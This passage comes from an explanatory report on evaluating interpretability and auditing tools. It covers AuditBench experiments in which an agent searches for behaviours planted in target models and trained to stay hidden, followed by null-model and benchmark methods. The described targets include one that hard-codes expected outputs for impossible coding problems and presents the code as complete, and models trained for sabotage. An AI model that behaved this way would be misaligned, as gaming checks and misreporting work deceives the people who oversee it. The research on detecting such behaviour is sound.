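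These averages combine very different results for different behaviours. Chatting was enough for the agent to reliably find flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, because the targets displayed them in ordinary answers. Tools could make more difference for behaviours that appear only in certain situations, but some tools helped the agent find one behaviour and made it worse at finding another. With Petri's reports, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for chat alone. But it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60 for chat alone.

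The figures in the table come from a second round of experiments. In the first round, an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. Some of the resulting models finished an answer and then invented the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this by having a language model scan 11,060 transcripts for behaviour that nobody had planted. A more targeted check flagged 2,240 transcripts, all but five of them from KTO models. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. The success rate for chat alone fell slightly, from about 37% to 35.5%, and scaffolded tools were still the best. But the bug shows that a target can have real faults besides the planted one, and an agent that reported only the unplanted faults would have failed the test.

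### How the target's training affects the result

Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on document models with SFT concealment and in 22.2% on transcript models with KTO concealment. On the second group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

How much internals tools helped also depended on how the models were trained. On document models with SFT concealment, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the corresponding transcript models, they changed it by less than one percentage point. With KTO concealment, they lowered it by 3.5 points on document models and 3.8 on transcript models. Whether a benchmark showed internals tools helping or hurting would therefore have depended on which of these models it included.

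Scaffolded text completion scored 86.6% on document models after SFT concealment and 82.6% after KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on transcript models. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the tool matches the format in which document models learned the behaviour. When such a model continues a text about PRISM-4, it may produce something close to its training documents. This is useful when the training data describe the fault, but if a model picks up a fault by accident, its training data may not contain a description to recover.

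Some targets might be easier to audit because they display their behaviour more often. To rule this out, Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian dishes or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. The success of activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and a related lens still varied widely with the training method.

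Most such targets get their quirk from extra training after the developer has finished training the model. When Szablewski and colleagues built the quirk into part of the developer's original training, it was often harder to find. It was generally much harder to find in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. The other training methods ranked differently depending on the quirk, the tool and the model family. These models have only about a billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size in larger models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a related pattern in models trained on medical questions. Measures of how realistic a target was correlated with how easily it could be audited, but this does not show that more realistic training caused the difference.

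A target also has to display the behaviour it is supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to display its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model. These criteria were strict, and the main results came from different models, based on Llama, which all displayed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. Still, an agent's failure on a target that rarely misbehaves is weak evidence against the tool.

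### Useful evidence and wrong answers

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without running a full investigation. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 received a tool's outputs all at once and made ten guesses. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told the hidden behaviour and judged whether individual outputs would have pointed an auditor towards it. Some tools that did well on these tests did not help the agent, a mismatch they call the tool-to-agent gap. Part of this gap is expected in the second test, because recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than working out the answer.

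The gap arose partly because the agent did not use its tools enough. In two-thirds of attempts with plain text completion, it never called the tool. Scaffolded text completion does the same thing to the target but writes a large set of prompts for the agent. On the document-model behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed, the agent with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of attempts. With prefilling, the agent often began the target's answer with words the target would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new.

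Automating the collection of evidence may help even where automating its interpretation does not. This could explain why the scaffolded tools helped, while data scientists given finished SHAP or GAM plots in the earlier experiment did worse than those who wrote their own code. A finished plot makes it easy to stop at the first plausible interpretation, whereas the scaffolded tools return a varied set of examples that the agent still has to interpret.

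Some tools distracted the agent. After reading Petri's reports, it questioned the target only about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of these attempts, it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the target wanted to preserve itself, which it almost never raised with chat alone. Under honesty steering, targets often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads. On document models with SFT concealment, Petri lowered the success rate by 5 points and honesty steering by 11.

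Treating a steered answer as a confession is procedural use. It assumes that a vector called "honesty" makes a model tell the truth. Sheshadri and colleagues calculated this vector for each target from one pair of transcripts that differed only in the assistant's last message, so it could also have captured differences between those messages other than honesty. Noël's probes were similarly sensitive to wording.

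Steering may also work much better when it is implemented differently. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) changed both how the steering is applied and which examples are used to find the honesty direction. With these changes, the agent succeeded in about 83–91% of attempts on document models, compared with 35–39% with the original steering tool and 42–44% without steering. The comparison leaves out the harder transcript models, but it suggests that the original tool's poor result came more from its implementation than from a limit of honesty steering.

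The agent did not always form the right hypothesis, even when it looked at good evidence. It succeeded with one target, a document model with SFT concealment that had been trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE helped because features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. It kept asking until it found that the target opposed regulation of AI but not of other fields.

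This case shows that an SAE can help, but it is not typical of the SAE's results. On the same target, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts with activation oracles, and in 15 of 16 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion. Sheshadri and colleagues had also used this target, along with 11 others, to tune their tools, including the filter that selects which SAE features the agent sees. The improvement might have been smaller on a target not used for tuning.

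In another case, the agent failed to use a relevant feature from the SAE. When this target gets an impossible programming problem, it writes code that returns the expected answers for the known test cases, then presents the code as a complete solution. The SAE returned a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent followed up with only general questions about puzzles and coding. The agent needed to give the target an impossible problem and read the code it wrote.

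The label about AI regulation may have been more informative than the one about programming problems. It names a subject, and asking the target about that subject was enough to reveal the behaviour. The label about programming problems describes the setting but not the fault, so the agent would have had to imagine how a model might cheat there. The agent also missed a behaviour that Petri's reports described directly. One target becomes more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent interpreted this as sycophancy.

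### Better tools and stronger agents

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents become more capable. Researchers could test this by improving the tool or, separately, the agent.

Shenoy and colleagues gave the *AuditBench* agent their add-on for self-reports. The agent succeeded in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. In the current *AuditBench* results, however, scaffolded text completion reaches 58.0%. The add-on's lead may therefore be much smaller than it first appeared, unless its result would also improve on the retrained models.

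Anthropic researchers have also developed natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in ordinary prose. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a test of the tool in an auditing game from the researchers' earlier work, with a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 as the target. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that agents with the tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed without access to the target's training data.

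A reader who took each sentence of the tool's output literally would often be misled, even though the output looks easy to read. According to the full account in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication for interpretability research, the descriptions often contain false details about the text the model was processing. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they then check with other methods.

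In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger agents on a different task, using behaviours that nobody had planted. One example involves a short function called `randomNum`, which takes two numbers named "max" and "min". Google's model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of values the function could return in 26 of 30 answers. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the misleading names apparently caused most of the mistakes.

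They turned experiments like this into questions with known answers. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. It worked either from the conversation alone or with up to five uses of an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE. None of the three tools improved its predictions, and the result was the same with agents built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 then spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help either.

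The tools' output changed some of the agents' predictions, but the helpful changes were offset by cases in which the output was misleading or lacked the necessary information. The output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For prompt changes that altered the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output made the causal link explicit in only 0.6% of cases, and even a more capable agent can't recover a link that is missing from the output.

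These agents could only read activations. They could not change the prompt or patch the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. An auditor can run such experiments, and in the successful *AuditBench* cases the agent used a tool's output to decide what to test next. The results of Karvonen and colleagues therefore don't contradict those successes, but they do give reason to doubt that a tool that helps find planted behaviours will also help explain natural ones.

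### What agents can tell us about people

*AuditBench* can't establish that a person without specialist training would struggle with an SAE if an AI agent does, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not give human auditors the same targets, tools and time. Haiku can read long lists of features quickly and probably knows more technical vocabulary than most lay users, but a person can spend days on a target, remember earlier experiments and ask a colleague for advice. The agent's success rate could therefore overestimate or underestimate that of beginners.

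People do not always outperform agents at interpretability work. In a test described in *Automating interpretability with agents*, specialists' explanations of SAE features scored 58%, compared with 82% for an agent's and 84% for those from an established automatic method. The authors suspect that the quality of the features limits the scores, and explaining a feature is a much narrower task than finding a hidden behaviour. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an expert would have succeeded wherever the agent failed.

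The scoring also makes *AuditBench* easier than a real audit in one respect, because an attempt with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success. Someone deciding whether to release a model would still need to find out which of the ten is true. Specialists could test each guess, but a user without that skill might act on a wrong one.

*AuditBench* also does not measure false alarms, since every target has a planted behaviour. An auditor who reported a hidden behaviour in every model could do well on it and still be useless in practice. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an agent identified three models trained to commit sabotage and did not flag either of two harmless ones. The saboteurs were easier targets because they had not been trained to hide, but the harmless models made it possible to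 test for false alarms.

The agent's mistakes resemble some that people made in earlier studies, such as the data scientist who accepted the spike at age 38 and the philosophy student who could not draw a conclusion from "steward". People could therefore plausibly neglect useful tools, follow false leads and fail to form the right hypothesis in an auditing game too, though how often they would do so is unknown.

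*AuditBench* has 14 planted behaviours, which makes it easier to test whether a tool helps human auditors. One person could audit several models, with the tool for some and without it for others, and would not know the next answer in advance. Researchers could compare specialists, data scientists and beginners this way, asking each for a single conclusion and including some models with no planted behaviour.

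## Checking whether a method finds structure that is not there

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signals significantly predicted the emotional situations. Because the salmon was dead, this finding could only have come from the analysis. A scan divides the brain into many small cubes, called voxels, and the analysis tested them without correcting for the number of tests. With that many tests, some voxels will pass by chance.

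Interpretability researchers can run the same kind of check with a null model, a comparison system that lacks the mechanism they are looking for. This is usually the same network with random weights. The paper's example is BERT, an older language model, with random weights in place of anything learned. The researchers ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then took the principal components of each layer's activations, the directions in which the activations vary most, and tested whether each component correlated with the reviews being positive or negative. Some correlations passed the usual threshold for significance. A simple probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. If a trained model had produced these results, someone could easily have reported that it represents sentiment.

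### Multiple testing

The usual threshold for statistical significance is a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship, so about one test in twenty passes even when there is none. Suppose a researcher tests 50 components in each of 12 layers for a relationship with sentiment, 600 tests in all. If no component is related to sentiment, about 30 will still look significant. If the tests are independent, the chance that no component looks significant is less than one in a trillion.

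The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here each test would need a p-value below 0.05/600, or about 0.00008, and the chance of even one false positive would be at most 5%. However, weak but real effects often fail this stricter threshold too. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass.

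Tests on a network are rarely independent, since each layer builds on the one before. The expected number of false positives is still 30, but they tend to come in clusters. A chance correlation in one layer can persist through the next few and look like a concept that forms in the middle of the network. Researchers also run tests they don't count. Someone who tries ten sets of prompts on four layers and reports the best result has run 40 tests. The same is true when software does this automatically and displays the best result.

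The paper left out the correction for multiple tests on purpose, to repeat the salmon mistake, and says the correlations in the random BERT would probably not survive it. The probe is a harder case because its correlation is real, so no such correction will remove it. A network with random weights still turns different words into different activations, and words like "awful" are more common in negative reviews, so the probe can predict sentiment from traces of the words. The result is misleading only if someone concludes that the network has learned about sentiment.

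### A test against random networks

To find out how much of a result comes from training, a researcher can compare the trained network with many random ones:

1. Choose a number that measures how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy on sentences it was not trained on.
2. Copy the network's architecture and fill it with random weights.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on the copy. This includes training a new probe and choosing the layer and settings again.
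4. Do this many times with new random weights.
5. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network.

If *k* of *B* random networks score at least as high, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

Adding 1 to both numbers counts the trained network as one of the group, so the p-value can never be zero.

Suppose a probe reaches 82% accuracy on a trained network. On 99 random networks, the same procedure averages 74%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and none reaches 82%, so the p-value is 1/100, or 0.01. The probe's accuracy on the trained network is 32 points above guessing, which would give 50%, but only 8 points above the average for random networks. The other 24 points, three-quarters of the probe's advantage over guessing, were available without training the network.

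Suppose the random networks had averaged 81% and the best had reached 81.9%. The p-value would still be 0.01, even though training added only one percentage point. A researcher should therefore report the size of the difference as well as the p-value.

Repeating the whole analysis gives the random networks the same number of chances to produce a good result. If the researcher tried 12 layers and reported the best, each random network's score should also be the best of its 12 layers. Testing each layer separately would require a correction for multiple comparisons, such as Bonferroni, which would lower the significance threshold to about 0.004. With 99 random networks the p-value can't go below 0.01, so no layer could pass, and the researcher would need at least 239 random networks.

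*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each. For film-review sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The gap grew in the later layers, so a larger experiment might have found a difference.

The second probe identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the embeddings, the initial vectors that represent each token, and remains after they pass through random layers.

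The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160m. The researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The score was *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average location. The embeddings alone scored about 0.45, and random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers scored slightly higher than the random ones. By the final layers the gap was about 25 standard deviations, partly because the random networks differed so little from one another. The model seems to learn something about geography in its later layers, but the embeddings already contain much of what the probe can read.

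### Heatmaps that ignore the model

The best-known test of this kind concerns saliency maps, heatmaps that show which pixels influenced an image classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) starts from a model with two inputs and the output *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set how strongly the output responds to each input. If the weights change from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3, the second input becomes more important than the first. A method that returns the same explanation for both models can't be describing either.

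They applied the same reasoning to image classifiers by comparing heatmaps from before and after replacing the weights with random ones throughout the network, cumulatively from layer to layer, or in a single layer. They also trained a model on shuffled labels, which should change the heatmaps too. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, names Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that did not depend on the model's weights or training data.

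Some heatmaps of this kind resemble the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using the classifier. A bird's outline looks like a sensible reason for the label "bird", so neither a lay user nor an expert could spot the problem from a single heatmap.

Some heatmap methods pass the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave the model's gradients unmodified responded to random weights. (Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each input, and Guided Backpropagation alters them.) *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result also depends on the images. On pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test because its heatmaps were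 visibly different for a random network.

Passing the weight-randomisation test is also weak evidence that a heatmap is faithful. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier whose heatmaps changed a great deal when the weights were randomised, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". But meaningless speckle that changed with the weights would pass too. The test can show that a method ignores the model, but a method that passes can still describe the model wrongly.

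### Features from networks that learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. To score the SAEs, they had a language model read texts that activated a feature and write an explanation of the feature. The language model then used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens in a text were the right ones, which should be easy if the explanation fits the feature.

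In many settings, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models, though the gap was wider for the smaller models. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that the score depends heavily on tokens being represented consistently in the input, and much less on what the model does with them.

The features did differ. In the random copies, a feature tended to respond to one token or a few, while in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as a feature for an abstract idea should. A feature that is active only on the word "river" is easy to explain and can score very well, but it shows only that the text contains that word.

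Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found learned features, not that SAEs fail to find them. Two earlier studies did tell trained networks from random ones, one using a similar score on one-layer language models and the other using models that play chess. Anyone who chooses an SAE by its published score still can't tell how high an SAE trained on a random network would have scored.

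### Algorithms that fit any network

Activation patching can have this problem too, even though it tests what a network does when an activation changes. If the search for a successful patch is flexible enough, it can find one almost anywhere. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed this for causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a given algorithm.

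The researcher writes down a simple algorithm and looks for a map that links parts of the network's activations to the algorithm's intermediate values. When a model completes "John gave a bottle of milk to", for example, one such value could be the order of the names. The researcher then takes the matching part of an activation from a second sentence and patches it into the network's run on the first. If the map is right, the network's answer should change exactly as the algorithm's would. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

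Researchers usually allow only linear maps, such as those that distributed alignment search finds. Sutter and colleagues allowed small neural networks, which are much more complicated maps. They proved that with no limit on the map, and under a few fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm fits any network perfectly. One assumption is that every layer preserves all the information about the input.

The proof assumes that the network can do the task, but in the experiments, complicated maps also reached 100% accuracy on the name task with Pythia models that had random weights. With a sufficiently complicated map, accuracy on the 410-million-parameter model was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to that accuracy only once training was complete.

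A complicated map can succeed because it can perform the task itself. It can recover the order of the names from the activation and then produce whatever new activation makes the network give the desired answer. Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting and note that the proof doesn't guarantee anyone could learn such a map from limited data. In the experiments, however, the maps also worked on examples they were not trained on.

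Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem but assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly. There is evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. A researcher who needs a more complicated map can at least run the same search on random networks. If the search also scores 100% on random networks, its score on the trained network is not evidence that the trained network implements the algorithm.

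### Testing a circuit against random circuits

Random weights are only one basis for comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, kept the trained weights and tested whether a proposed circuit has the properties that an ideal circuit should have. They used three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random example, the circuit should be as likely to outperform the full model as the full model is to outperform the circuit.
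- **Independence:** after the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit should matter.

Testing whether a circuit is minimal requires a standard for how much each connection has to matter. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new connections, which is presumably useless, and measure how much the output changes. They repeat this process and count a connection in the original circuit as unnecessary if removing it changes the output no more than removing the added connections did. Because they test many connections, they apply the Bonferroni correction.

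They tested two circuits that people had built into models by hand and four that researchers had discovered in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating an earlier pattern | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name task | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

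Passing these tests is weaker evidence for a circuit than it might seem, because each test starts from the assumption that the circuit is ideal and fails it only if the data contradict this. Even a poor circuit could pass if there were too few examples. The Bonferroni correction also makes it harder to show that a connection is unnecessary, which helps large circuits pass the minimality test.

A circuit that fails a test can still have some value. Shi and colleagues describe the discovered circuits as far from being random parts of the model. In two of them, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model, which suggests that these two were roughly right but too large.

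A more flexible test is whether the proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than most random circuits, for example 90% of them. The researcher chooses the random circuits, and large ones are usually harder to beat than small ones because they contain more of the model. "Better than random" therefore means little unless the researcher describes the random circuits.

### Four types of failure

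*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that people often lump together as fragility:

- **Estimation error:** the result would change with another sample, random seed or experimental setting, or disappear after a correction for multiple tests. The salmon result belongs here, and so does some of the variation between patching results.
- **A poor model class:** even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly. In the earlier SHAP example, an explanation that gives A and B one fixed effect each can match the model's predictions for either feature alone, but then it gives 40 for both together, when the model gives 60.
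- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well, so the evidence can't determine which is right.
- **A measurement that does not match the claim:** a probe shows that someone can read a concept from the activations, and a researcher reports that the model computes or uses it.

Each problem needs a different remedy. Larger samples, repeated runs and corrections for multiple tests deal with estimation error. Measuring how well the best explanation fits exposes a poor model class. Null models help most when the measurement does not match the claim. For example, a random network would probably preserve much of the layout that confounded the test-awareness probe, so a probe trained on one might have scored nearly as well and revealed the problem. None of these remedies solves non-identifiability.

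### When several explanations fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied non-identifiability in networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. They trained many such networks to compute XOR, a logic gate that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 ("A or B") and that the inputs are not both 1 ("not both"), then output 1 if both checks succeed.

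Méloux and colleagues examined a trained network with three neurons in its first hidden layer. The second neuron fitted "not both", and the first and third each fitted "A or B", so they could place "A or B" in either one. They tested both versions by swapping activations between inputs and comparing the results with the algorithm, and both got perfect scores.

Suppose a researcher now tests each version against 99 random networks and none gets a perfect score, so both versions have a p-value of 0.01. The researcher can conclude that neither fits by chance, but can't tell which neuron the network uses for "A or B", or whether it uses both. Testing 10,000 random networks wouldn't help, because both versions would still score the same on the trained network.

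In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 ways to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates. When they started from two possible algorithms instead, they found 159 ways to map them onto the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one.

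The totals overstate how much some of these explanations differ. In the three-neuron example, the second neuron computes "not both" under one formula. Under another, it computes "both", and the later steps are reversed to match. Many people would call these the same explanation with different labels. Explanations that place "A or B" in different neurons disagree more substantially.

These tiny networks are also very different from language models. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity for each gate. But in a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. Nobody can list all the explanations for a language model, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

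Choosing the simplest explanation does not always work, because two explanations can be equally simple. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with a single input that is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces every output, and so does an equally simple circuit with only B.

A further experiment can distinguish between the circuits. If the input is set to 0 and A is forced to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0, so that circuit is wrong. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. The researcher could design this experiment because they already knew the two routes. In a large model, finding an experiment that distinguishes between two explanations can be the hardest part, and in the XOR network the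 swaps did not distinguish between them.

### Objections

A random network still carries information from its input, and Heap and colleagues suggest that an SAE trained on one might faithfully describe the simple processing it does. If so, the explanation isn't false, and finding it shouldn't count against the method. When a trained model only matches a random network's score, the researcher can't credit the information the method finds to training, but the model may still contain it. Someone who wants to sort film reviews by sentiment can still use a probe that works, whether or not the information comes from training.

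Different null models also test different things. Randomizing all the network's weights shows what the architecture and the input provide without training. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the other weights, as in the experiment with place names, shows what the later layers add. Shuffling the sentiment labels tests only whether the activations are related to sentiment at all, and the probe on the random BERT could pass that test. Randomly rotating a layer's activations can test a claim about individual neurons, but it is almost useless for testing a linear probe, which can usually learn from the rotated activations just as well.

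"Random weights" can mean different things. Heap and colleagues made some random copies whose weights had the same average and spread as the trained model's. SAE measurements on these copies were closer to the trained model's than measurements on the model before training were. A researcher who wants a favourable result could choose the null model whose measurements differ most from the trained model's.

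Software could still run a few of these comparisons by default. Some need at most one extra run of the model, so they are practical for large models too. Users who couldn't write such a control themselves would then see, for example, that a probe scored 82% on the trained network and 74% on random ones. Researchers would have to test whether users interpret the second number correctly. Someone would also have to choose a null model that suits the user's claim, because the default is set before the user makes one.

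Null tests are also unsuited to some work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them. For example, the SAE features about AI regulation helped the *AuditBench* agent by suggesting what to ask, so scoring them against random SAEs would have added little.

An explanation can be useful without being the only one. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly on the grounds that its explanations are useful, because they let people predict and control a model's behaviour. A claim of usefulness still needs a comparison, since a method that seems to help may do no better on a trained network than on a random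 one.

Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on how it will be used. In the network with two copies of the input, the circuit with only A always predicts the output correctly in normal use. But deleting A to stop the network from outputting 1 changes nothing, because B still works.

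## Benchmarks for explanations and tools

Researchers have often tested new interpretability methods on models, prompts and metrics of their own choosing, which makes it hard to tell whether a new method improves on older ones. A benchmark fixes these choices so that all methods are tested under the same conditions. Benchmark designers score methods in several ways. Some build a network whose workings they already know and check whether a method can recover them. Others compare a method's explanation with one that human experts have published. Designers can also set a task with a measurable result and test whether the method beats simpler alternatives. A method can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, and a high score supports a different conclusion under each.

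### Networks with a known circuit

A program called Tracr compiles a short algorithm into the weights of a small network, so researchers can check explanations of the network against that algorithm. Miller and colleagues tested circuit-finding methods on a tiny network compiled this way. InterpBench, a later benchmark, instead uses networks trained to contain a circuit that its designers specified in advance.

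*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) followed InterpBench in training a model to do the name task with a known circuit. Each method tested scored every connection in the model for importance. *MIB* then calculated how often a connection from the circuit outscored one from outside it. A perfect method gets 1, and guessing gets about 0.5.

The best method, a form of attribution patching, scored 0.81. Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each connection without running a separate patch for each one. Running all the patches gives the exact effects and should be more accurate, but it scored 0.28, below a set of random importance scores (0.44). Mueller and colleagues suggest this could be because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. They also point out that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many together.

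A high score shows that a method can recover a circuit of this kind from a network that has one. It is less certain that the method can do the same in an ordinary language model, because the known circuits are handmade and fairly simple, while ordinary models have complications such as backup heads. In blind tests of auditing tools, success depended heavily on how the experimenters had planted the behaviour, and the same could be true of planted circuits. A low score is more informative. If a method can't find a simple circuit that is certainly there, there is little reason to trust it on a model where the answer is unknown. This assumes that the answer key suits the method, which was not the case at first in the experiment by Miller and colleagues.

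### Agreement with published explanations

Experts' existing explanations of circuits in ordinary models offer a more realistic answer key. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether an investigator agent could reproduce six of these explanations. Two concerned the name task, in different models. The others covered choosing a later year, completing acronyms, naming an object's colour, and keeping track of which box holds which object. The circuits ranged in size from 8 to 64 attention heads.

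The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of each circuit's components and 20 prompts, and had to work out what each component did. It could use the logit lens, activation patching and records of which tokens each head attended to. In each round, it read its latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 judged which published descriptions each explanation matched. Across all runs, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component analysis.

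For comparison, the same model received a fixed set of results for ten prompts and wrote its explanation in a single pass, with no further experiments. Both systems produced explanations reasonably close to the published ones, and neither was consistently better. On this evidence, letting the agent design its own experiments made little difference. But Haklay and colleagues argue that the scores are a poor measure of what either system can do.

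Part of the problem is that the published answers may be incomplete. One paper had labelled a head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not show this consistently, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of general text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The label is compatible with this result, since the head may still attend to the previous token more often than to any other position, and the original paper was describing its role in the name task. But the label leaves out what the head did in more than half of the examples, and an agent that gave a fuller description could lose marks. In the box-tracking circuit, both systems also found heads that did not consistently do what the original paper reported.

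The agent may also have known some of the answers already. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the name-task circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the heads by layer and number and gave their functions. GPT-5, which marked the answers, could recall the circuit too. A reader of the agent's work would probably have missed this, because Claude never said it recognised the task, seldom used the original paper's terms, and still made mistakes. For the box-tracking task, Claude did not claim to know the published work but could guess a similar algorithm. Researchers have explained only a few behaviours in this much detail, so the range of plausible answers is narrow.

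To test whether the systems used their evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results for the name task with randomly shuffled copies. Accuracy barely changed until the shuffled copies made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped sharply. A system reciting from memory would not have been affected, so the evidence mattered. The results at lower noise are harder to interpret, because the systems may have relied on memory or may have detected the real pattern despite the noise. For instance, if a head always attends to the same name, that pattern will recur on every prompt, while the shuffled peaks land in different places.

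The scores also do not measure how a system reached its answer. The agent tested its ideas on new kinds of sentence, such as ones where both people do something, or where a company and a client replace the two people. The single-pass system could not do this. An investigator would value those tests because they show whether an explanation holds beyond the original prompts, but the agent gets no credit for them if its final description matches the same published explanation as the single-pass system's.

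A high score therefore shows that a system can produce the explanation experts gave for a well-known circuit. It is weak evidence that the system could explain a circuit nobody has studied, which is when people would need it. A better test would use analyses that researchers had kept out of the model's training data, and check that the model could not guess them.

### Swapping components that share a function

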